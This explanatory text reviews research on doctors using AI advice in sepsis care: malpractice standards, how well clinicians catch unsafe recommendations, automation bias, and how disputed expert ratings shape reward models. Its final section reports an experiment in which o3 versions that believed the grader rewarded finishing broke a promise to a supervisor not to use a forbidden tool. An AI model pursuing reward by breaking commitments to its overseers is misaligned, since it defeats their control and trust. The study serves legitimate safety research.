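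By that reasoning, a doctor who thinks an AI's unusual suggestion is unreasonable, and has such support, need not mention it. If she thinks it is reasonable, she should tell the patient about it along with the usual options. The McCulloch family's lawyers objected that a patient may never learn of a treatment he would have wanted. The same objection applies to AI advice that a doctor has dismissed.

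American states vary in how much expert support a doctor needs to defend a rare practice. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet on his leg, and experts disagreed about the technique. The trial judge told the jury that support from "reputable and respected" experts was enough, and the jury found for the surgeon. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial. Under its "two schools of thought" rule, a doctor has a complete defence if a considerable number of respected professionals advocate the treatment. They need not be a majority, but a small minority is not enough, and the court declined to set a number.

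Arizona, Florida and Washington had instead required only a "respectable minority". *Panacea or Pandora's Box* lists a third American test, based on what a reasonable and prudent doctor would do. If only a handful of specialists in the country would give the sepsis patient 250 ml, the doctor might be liable for giving it in Pennsylvania but not in Arizona.

Pennsylvania does not require the support to be in print. In *Gala v. Hamilton*, which FindLaw reproduces, surgeons had removed a tumour from a nerve in a man's neck under local anaesthetic. No medical literature discussed which anaesthetic to use, but the court held that expert testimony could establish a school of thought. It contrasted this with an earlier dental case in which the experts had relied on old texts and none had used the disputed injection. The contrast could matter for AI advice, because a model may find a treatment in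 the literature that no doctor uses any more, and a doctor who followed it would struggle to find experts to testify for her.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts consult, has moved away from custom. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the restatement of malpractice law it finalised in 2024 uses customary practice to inform the standard of care, but not to determine it. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that juries may sometimes override custom that falls short of contemporary standards, and that evidence-based guidelines carry weight. A court that took this view would have more room to excuse a doctor who followed good evidence against common practice, and to blame one who followed a common but harmful practice.

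### Liability for following or rejecting an AI

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that because the law protects doctors who give standard care, a doctor who gives nonstandard care on an AI's advice may be liable if the patient is harmed. In MedTech Dive's summary, this gives doctors an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Doctors who did so would ignore the AI's unusual recommendations, including those that are better than standard care.

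Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on potential jurors. About 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German participants because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of juries.

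| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

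In 2020, the AI's backing raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points whether or not she gave the standard dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68, so rejecting nonstandard advice did not protect her. By 2023, the AI's backing raised the rating by only 0.42 points among Americans, and none of the three groups clearly rated accepting nonstandard advice differently from rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues call those two decisions equivalent, but their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. With only 248 German physicians, the result is compatible with anything from no difference to a preference of about two-thirds of a point for accepting the advice.

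These studies weaken the claim that following unusual AI advice is legally reckless, but they differed greatly from a trial. Participants heard no expert witnesses, did not deliberate, and gave ratings rather than verdicts. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks. More people remained in the groups where the physician accepted the advice (761) than in the groups where she rejected it (595), but the results held when the researchers included everyone.

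The nonstandard dose was also five times the standard one. A hospital's safety limits should stop such a dose until someone explains it, yet potential jurors thought a physician who gave it on the AI's advice was fairly reasonable. Surveys of blame are therefore a poor guide to which advice is dangerous, and a doctor who followed the AI to avoid blame could harm her patients.

Doctors may face claims whichever way they decide. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for the final decision. It adds that as AI tools become accurate and standard, a doctor could be negligent for not using one that would have prevented an error. In an opinion article, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sokol reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service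 in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, and that the regulator of British doctors has received referrals about misuse of AI.

Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation beyond "the AI said so", and to write that reason down. For the sepsis patient, "AI advised 250 ml" would be a poor note. A better one might record that an ultrasound scan showed a weak heart, that two specialists who had not seen the AI's dose did not consider 250 ml dangerous, and that the doctor planned to check his blood pressure every half hour and give more fluid if it fell.

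## How well human reviewers catch unsafe advice

The five checks for the sepsis doctor protect her patient only if she recognises dangerous advice. Researchers have tested this by showing doctors a mix of good and bad advice and counting how much of the bad advice they reject. The results vary widely. Intensive care doctors in one experiment rejected most of the dangerous doses, while radiologists in another usually accepted the AI's mistakes.

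### A simulated intensive care ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors, one at a time, in a mock ward at Imperial College London. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed her the AI's doses. The researchers had invented these doses, but they told the doctors that the AI had done well on old records and had not yet been tested on new patients.

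The doctor could then change her doses and ask again for senior help. She was also asked separately how far she agreed with the AI and whether she would stop its doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. A doctor who would have given a little more fluid might disagree with the advice but not stop the doses.

Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe, meaning they called for far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. One would have sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure was already high.

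Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts cases where doctors did not stop the unsafe advice but asked for a senior opinion. These percentages imply that doctors failed to stop 13 unsafe recommendations, and that they asked for a senior opinion on 7 of those but not on the other 6.

The paper's abstract compares the 92% with the 29% for safe advice, but the 29% leaves out requests for help. Doctors asked for a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so they must have stopped or referred between 36% and 65% of them. They also wanted help with 40% of patients before seeing any advice, so the AI's bad doses did not prompt all the requests that followed them.

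Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped. They chose doses that most specialists would consider inappropriate, so every unsafe recommendation was also unusual. The experiment therefore can't show whether doctors would catch advice that is harmful but common, such as keyhole surgery for an arthritic knee. The doctors also didn't have other patients waiting, whereas on a real ward they would.

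The doctors' own starting doses varied widely, even though they all had the same information about each patient. The doctors who missed the most unsafe advice chose starting doses further from the average, but the relationship was not statistically significant. There were so few misses that the study could have detected only a strong relationship. Hospitals therefore have no good evidence for excluding doctors with unusual dosing habits from reviewing the AI.

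For one of each doctor's two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors (5%), both junior, gave in and accepted advice they had intended to stop, but a real colleague could be more persuasive than someone reading from a script.

Doctors who reject a dose may still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a standard formula:

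influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.1 units of vasopressor, sees the AI recommend 0.6, and settles on 0.2. The AI's influence is the change in her dose divided by the gap between her first dose and the AI's, which is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. She would stop the AI's dose, but she has still doubled her own. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were extreme, vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors whose doses shifted most tended to ask for a second opinion, which is reassuring if a senior colleague is available.

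### False alarms and vigilance

A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. No hospital would use an AI that bad, and when unsafe advice is rarer, a larger share of the stopped recommendations will be safe. If doctors kept stopping 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice, the results for 10,000 recommendations would be:

| Unsafe recommendations | Unsafe ones stopped | Safe ones stopped | Share of stopped advice that is unsafe |
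|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3, as in the experiment | 2,767 | 1,933 | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 830 | 2,610 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 2,871 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 2,897 | 0.3% |

If 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe, doctors will stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one they stop. If each stop takes five minutes to sort out, the hospital would spend about three hours of a doctor's time for each unsafe recommendation it caught. That is worthwhile if the recommended dose would have killed someone. For half of the stops to be correct, doctors would have to stop fewer than 1% of safe recommendations, instead of 29%.

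If the AI is better than the doctors, stopping its safe advice wastes time and also means that patients miss out on better treatment. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, yet on average they did no better with its help, because they gave its answers too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes showing the AI's answer only to doctors who are unsure. Doctors would then disagree with the AI less often, but those who were confident and wrong would not see an answer that could correct them.

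Rare errors are also harder to notice. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When one picture in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they knew how common these were. They missed fewer when cancerous cells were more common. Intensive care doctors may perform differently from students sorting cells, but they would probably catch less than 83% of dangerous doses if they met one in every 100 patients instead of one in every three.

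Adding reviewers may not solve this. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of unsafe recommendations, they miss 22% when they decide by majority vote. But if each misses 51.1%, they miss 51.6% by majority vote. Epping and colleagues also found that larger groups missed more of the rare cancerous cells in the students' real votes. A hospital would catch more unsafe advice if it blocked any recommendation that even one reviewer objected to, but it would also get more false alarms.

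Practice with known answers seems to help. In a second experiment, people on a commercial labelling platform sorted pictures, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in other pictures with known answers and told people whether they had judged these correctly. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining pictures when half of the feedback pictures showed cancerous cells than when a fifth did. A hospital could add known overdoses to its doctors' review exercises and tell them afterwards which they missed. It should do this in a simulator or with old records, because a planted overdose on a real ward could reach a patient.

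The hospital can also send reviewers a smaller and riskier set of recommendations. If software blocks doses beyond the safety limits and sends reviewers only the unusual doses within those limits, perhaps 1 in 10 of the doses they see will be unsafe, and about a quarter of their decisions to stop a dose will be correct. The hospital would still have to use its outcome data to look for common mistakes.

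### Explanations and the pull of a suggested dose

Designers often add explanations to AI advice, hoping that doctors who see the reasoning will notice when the advice is wrong. The screen in the mock ward showed four kinds of explanation, including the patient measurements that had supposedly mattered most and the predicted effect on the risk of death. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used glasses that recorded where 19 of the doctors looked.

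The doctors looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommended doses. The doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations, and Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not go back to the monitor or the chart to work out what was wrong. They still rated the explanations as useful, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A doctor's rating of an explanation was unrelated to how much she had looked at it.

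This is weak evidence that doctors ignore explanations when it matters. Doctors looked at each kind of explanation 25% more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 94 looks, compared with 75 for safe advice), but Nagendran and colleagues say that their sample was too small to tell whether such a difference was real. The study does show that an overseer shouldn't rely on doctors' opinions of an explanation to decide whether it works.

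A larger experiment measured how explanations of AI advice affect the doses doctors prescribe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with a simple explanation. The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one. Seeing other doctors' choices shifted them by 70 ml, but this was not statistically significant.

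The doctors' doses also varied more when the suggested dose was higher than doctors would usually give, and less when it was lower. This is possibly because a dose can't fall below zero, which leaves less room to differ at the low end. An AI that recommends less fluid and more vasopressor might therefore make doctors' fluid doses more alike and their vasopressor doses less alike.

### Poor advice in complex sepsis cases

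The doses in the mock ward were either reasonable or extreme. Real advice is more often mediocre, and doctors may want it most in complicated cases, where it tends to be worse. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a real AI that finds the 100 most similar patients in old records and recommends the treatment followed by the fewest deaths. In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 other patients, the AI scored higher than the doctors overall, but its advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

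The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians between four and six complex cases each, with about 15 possible treatments per case. Five specialists had rated every treatment from most likely to harm the patient to most likely to help, without seeing the AI's advice. A physician's choice counted as optimal if no other treatment for that case had a higher rating. The physicians got advice in one of three forms, and each also did one case with no advice:

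| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than they would have by following it, but it is less clear that the advice helped them. They did better than physicians without advice by 9 percentage points, though chance could plausibly explain that difference (p = 0.077). They also did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002), but the evidence was much weaker in the analysis Sivaraman and colleagues planned in advance, which used the full range of ratings (p = 0.049).

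The physicians seem to have treated poor recommendations as a starting point. When the AI recommended a poor treatment, many chose one that was a single step away, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away. In one case, physicians who saw the AI's advice were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that made the vasopressor depend on how the patient responded to fluid. The AI could not have suggested this, because its list of treatments had no conditional plans.

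Physicians also showed signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen the recommendation, and the increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good. When the AI wrongly advised against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

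The optimal choices are only what five specialists thought best after discussing the treatments they had disagreed about most. Physicians without advice chose nearly eight different treatments per case on average, and some physicians marked wrong may have made defensible choices. A safety test should instead count how often advice leads physicians to choose a treatment the specialists consider harmful.

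### Over-reliance on language models

Another problem is that language models can support a wrong answer with fluent reasons and real sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

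Physicians mostly gave up correct answers when the AI's citations looked convincing. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources more kindly. Still, the sepsis doctor should keep this result in mind when she checks the AI's sources.

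Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included evaluating AI output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. The planted errors lowered overall diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

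Experience partly protects doctors from bad AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists assessed written breast imaging cases with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was badly wrong, the less experienced trainees chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases, down from 77.3%. Among those who had completed a placement in breast imaging, the figure barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

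*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists did much worse when AI suggestions were wrong, even if they were very experienced. They read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

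Several differences may explain why doctors in the mock ward did so much better. They had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's, and they knew that nobody had tested the AI on new patients. They also had to say whether they would stop each recommendation. Above all, a huge overdose is easier to recognise than a mammogram rating that is slightly off. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

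Over-reliance may do little harm when the AI is rarely wrong and the reviewer can check the evidence directly. In a trial of AI help for lung pathology, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists made a harmful error by adopting its answer in 12, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The pathologists could check the AI's answer against the slide, but the sepsis doctor has no such check.

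Reviewers do worse when the AI's output looks like routine paperwork. In a simulation, primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients and missed about two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply.

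An overseer also cannot tell from reviewers' confidence whether they have checked properly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised AI agents writing code. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more of the defects on some tasks than on others. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not run the test that would have exposed a hidden fault. A doctor who has carefully checked an AI's sources may feel just as sure of its advice, even though she needed a scan of the patient's heart to judge it.

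### Judging first, asking about danger and referring upwards

Doctors are often advised to reach their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians who diagnosed written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

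This is evidence against having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's advice, at least when the AI is usually right. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following its advice was a good strategy. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not plant errors to test that. Judging first also records the doctor's own choice, which is needed for a trial of the AI's unusual advice.

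The sepsis doctor should also keep her answer from the AI until it has given its own. If she types "I plan to give a litre" and the AI recommends a litre, she has not gained a second opinion. In the trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it was not given them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also warns that a model can present a doctor's view as if it had reached it independently.

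Asking an overseer "would you stop this?" separately from "do you agree?" helps them distinguish unsafe advice from advice that is merely unusual. Nobody has yet shown that asking both questions improves decisions, and the doctors in the mock ward still stopped 29% of safe advice after the researchers had explained the difference. A hospital could also ask anyone who stops a recommendation to name the harm they expect. A colleague can check an answer like "fluid in the lungs, because his heart is weak", while an answer like "less than I would give" suggests that the advice is only unusual.

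Doctors also need an easy way to get help. In the mock ward, junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%. With those requests included, juniors stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations, about the same as the seniors' 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors should perhaps use some tools only when a senior colleague is available.

The senior colleague could soon get too many requests for help. If 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe and doctors ask for help as often as they did in the simulation, 10,000 recommendations will produce about 3,600 requests, of which 57 will concern unsafe advice. Real doctors would probably ask less often, because they would sometimes have to wake a consultant at night, which nobody had to do in the simulation. A hospital could have doctors call the senior colleague only about advice they think is dangerous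 or can't judge, and settle ordinary differences over dose without calling.

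## Training AI on judgments that experts dispute

Reviewers will always miss some unsafe advice, so developers try to make the AI give less of it by training it on experts' judgments of its answers. The makers of the best-known language models now employ psychologists and psychiatrists for this purpose, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute. But training usually needs a single score for each answer, which is a problem when experts score the same answer differently.

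### How judgments become a reward

Experts either rate the AI's answers one by one or pick the better of two. They can't judge every answer the AI writes during training, so developers use their judgments to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how experts would score new answers. The AI then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the AI on the comparisons directly.)

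With comparisons, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that an expert prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If 90% of experts prefer A, the reward model learns to score it 2.2 points above B. The gap is 0.4 if 60% prefer A, and zero if they split evenly. A gap of zero can mean that every expert found the answers equally good, or that half thought A excellent and B harmful while the other half thought the reverse. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds that comparisons don't record why experts chose an answer, so a reward model may learn from superficial features, such as length or politeness.

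### What averaging does

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has hardly left her flat since her divorce. Half the psychiatrists on a panel want a directive answer, with steps to take and advice to see a doctor. The other half want an answer that mostly listens. They rate three answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Half the experts | The other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 5 | 1 | 3 |
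| Listening | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Bland | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An AI trained on the averages will learn to give the bland answer, even though every psychiatrist preferred a different one. If 60% of the panel favoured the directive answer, it would average 3.4 and the bland answer would still win. A majority vote would choose the directive answer if 51% favoured it, and the views of the other 49% would have no effect.

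If the psychiatrists compare answers instead of rating them, the bland answer loses its advantage. Half of them prefer it to the directive answer, and half prefer it to the listening answer, so all three get the same score. What the AI learns may then depend on something irrelevant, such as whether the reward model tends to score long answers higher.

The bland answer is sometimes a reasonable choice. If a rating of 1 means that an answer could drive the woman to harm herself, the best answer may be one that no expert considers dangerous. But a 1 may only mean that the psychiatrist would have worded the answer differently, and the average rating doesn't distinguish the two. Developers should therefore ask experts separately whether an answer is dangerous.

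### Averaging and discussion as cures for error

Averages and majority votes work best when there is a right answer and experts miss it by accident. In such cases, training on wrong labels can make a model much less accurate. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that about 27% of the original answers to a set of medical calculations differed from the revised ones. A model trained on the revised answers got 71.4% of test questions right, while one trained on the originals got 62.6%. The researchers marked both models against revised answers, which favours the first model, but a corrected calculation is probably better than the one it replaced.

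Developers can also have experts discuss their ratings until they agree, which is called adjudication. This makes sense if somebody misread the answer or overlooked a fact, but discussion can't uncover a right answer if there isn't one. Jafari and colleagues, who ran the study of three psychiatrists, doubt it would have helped. Their experts had already practised together, and more discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgment.

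Adding raters makes an average more stable, whatever the cause of the disagreement. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* similar raters is:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When the psychiatrists scored how clear responses were about the AI's limits, *r* was only 0.087. By this formula, a developer would need to average the scores of 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which researchers often call excellent. But a reward model trained on those averages would still reward a compromise that perhaps none of the 32 supports.

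### Keeping the spread of opinion

A reward model can predict the spread of experts' ratings as well as their average. It could give the directive answer a mean of 3 with a wide spread, and the bland answer a mean of 3.5 with no spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that a model of this kind beat the alternatives on four sets of disputed preferences, both when predicting people's choices and when used to train an AI. Comparisons between answers can't determine the spread on their own, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The method therefore adds two reference points, or anchors, to fix the scale.

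A mean and a spread still describe ratings poorly when raters split into two camps. A bell curve centred on 3 implies that many psychiatrists would give the directive answer a 3, when none would. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that learns the full distribution of ratings. The model predicted distributions with several peaks more often when people disagreed strongly, which suggests that raters often form camps. Apparent camps can also arise by chance when only a few people rate each answer, so a developer should check whether the same people consistently land on the same side.

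Another approach is to train several reward models instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose a set of models so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models preferring one answer matches the share of people who prefer it. For the woman's question, two models would be enough, one for each half of the panel. The method doesn't need to know who gave which rating, so it works on old data. But if every psychiatrist had chosen by tossing a coin, the choices would also have split evenly, and the same two models would have fitted them. Developers who want to distinguish schools of thought from random inconsistency need to record who gave each rating.

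They also have to decide how the AI should handle the range of expert judgments. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes an AI that presents the range of reasonable answers, one that users can steer towards a particular view, and one that gives each answer as often as people in some population would. The last is useful for predicting what people will do, but it is an odd way to give advice, because the sepsis patient would get one litre or three depending on luck. Presenting both options is more useful to a doctor with time to read them.

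### Modelling each school

Jury learning makes the choice of experts explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer then decides what kinds of raters fill the jury's seats. A crisis line, for example, might give most of the seats to psychiatrists who put safety first. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their verdicts and combines the results. Someone still has to justify the allocation of seats, but others can see it and object.

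A 2025 competition tested how well such predictions work. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, asked teams to predict both the spread of ratings for each text and the ratings of individual people. The three teams that did best overall at predicting the spread all did so by predicting individuals first. Their success with individuals varied greatly between tasks:

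| Task | People who rated | Error of the best system | Error from always giving the most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Logical inference | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |

(For irony and inference, the error is the share of labels predicted wrongly. For the other two, it is the average distance from the true rating, as a share of the scale.)

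The systems did far better on the tasks with four raters than on those with hundreds. Those four had also written explanations for their ratings, which the leading systems used, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from having many ratings from each person. Either way, the hospital would probably learn more from ten doctors who judge every case and give their reasons than from 500 who judge a few cases each. Every rater in the competition also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether the systems could predict a newly hired doctor's judgments.

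The overall winners found that examples of a person's past ratings helped a lot, while details like age and gender made almost no difference. Another team got some benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Still, a developer who wants to identify schools of medical thought should start with how doctors judge cases.

If experts differ because of their values, the AI can take those values as an input. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) is part of the research on steering models towards explicitly stated values. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts should declare their clinical approach before rating, so that developers can label each rating with it. The sepsis patient's family could then say which risks he would accept, and the AI could draw on the judgments of doctors who make the same trade-off. This won't help if the doctors disagree about what the fluid will do. The approach is also harder to use in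 a general-purpose chatbot, which often doesn't know whether its user is curious or in crisis.

### A direct comparison of methods

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared five ways of handling disagreement. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven small models to be less toxic. An AI grader scored the results from 0 to 1:

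| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and they concluded that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it discards the record of who disagreed with whom, so the benefit may have come mostly from finer scores. In a separate test, training on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a yes-or-no scale.

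Training only on the answers people agreed about did worst, at least partly because so little data remained. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, which left about 260. The result is therefore only weak evidence against using agreement for safety limits.

The raters were members of the public, and most people want less toxicity. The experiment can't show which method would best serve a patient whose values differ from the majority's. Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. These models differed by only 0.035 to 0.049 on the qualities tested. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with alphas of 0.33 to 0.44, so none of these groups is a school of thought with a shared standard.

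### Whether disagreement is noise or information

Some researchers treat much of this disagreement as noise. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) gives people's preferences less weight the more they conflict with a general reward model, partly on the grounds that extreme disagreement is more likely to be an error. That is sensible for careless raters, but it could also have discounted the first surgeons to doubt keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues, by contrast, that several interpretations can be valid and that the method of combining them determines which ones a model can learn.

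How to treat disagreement in training data depends on why the experts disagree. If the cause is random inconsistency or differences in skill, it makes more sense to treat the disagreement as error. If the experts lacked information, the question needs to be clearer before anyone trains on the answers.

The case for preserving disagreement is strongest when experts hold different values, because more data won't show that either side is mistaken. When experts disagree about what works, the case depends on the evidence. As long as nobody knows whether one litre of fluid is better than three, a developer who discards the minority view may be discarding the right answer. If a good trial settles the question, the losing view is wrong and should no longer shape the AI's advice.

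Developers seldom have the data to tell these causes apart. According to a review that Jafari and colleagues cite, most reports on training from human feedback omit how well the raters agreed. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement separately for each quality and averaging ratings only where agreement is adequate. By the usual threshold for a single rater, no quality in their own study would qualify.

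A compromise is to use disputed ratings but lower the reward where people disagree, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026). This discourages the AI from pursuing high scores based on disputed judgments. But in the example of the divorced woman, it would increase the bland answer's lead, because that is the only answer the psychiatrists agree on. A developer who wants to avoid bland advice could send disputed cases to a person instead.

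### Learning to please the grader

All these methods produce a score, and the AI may learn to pursue the score instead of giving good advice. This is hard to detect from the AI's behavior, because whenever the grader rewards helpful answers, an AI pursuing the score behaves the same as one trying to help.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got round this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to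 use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

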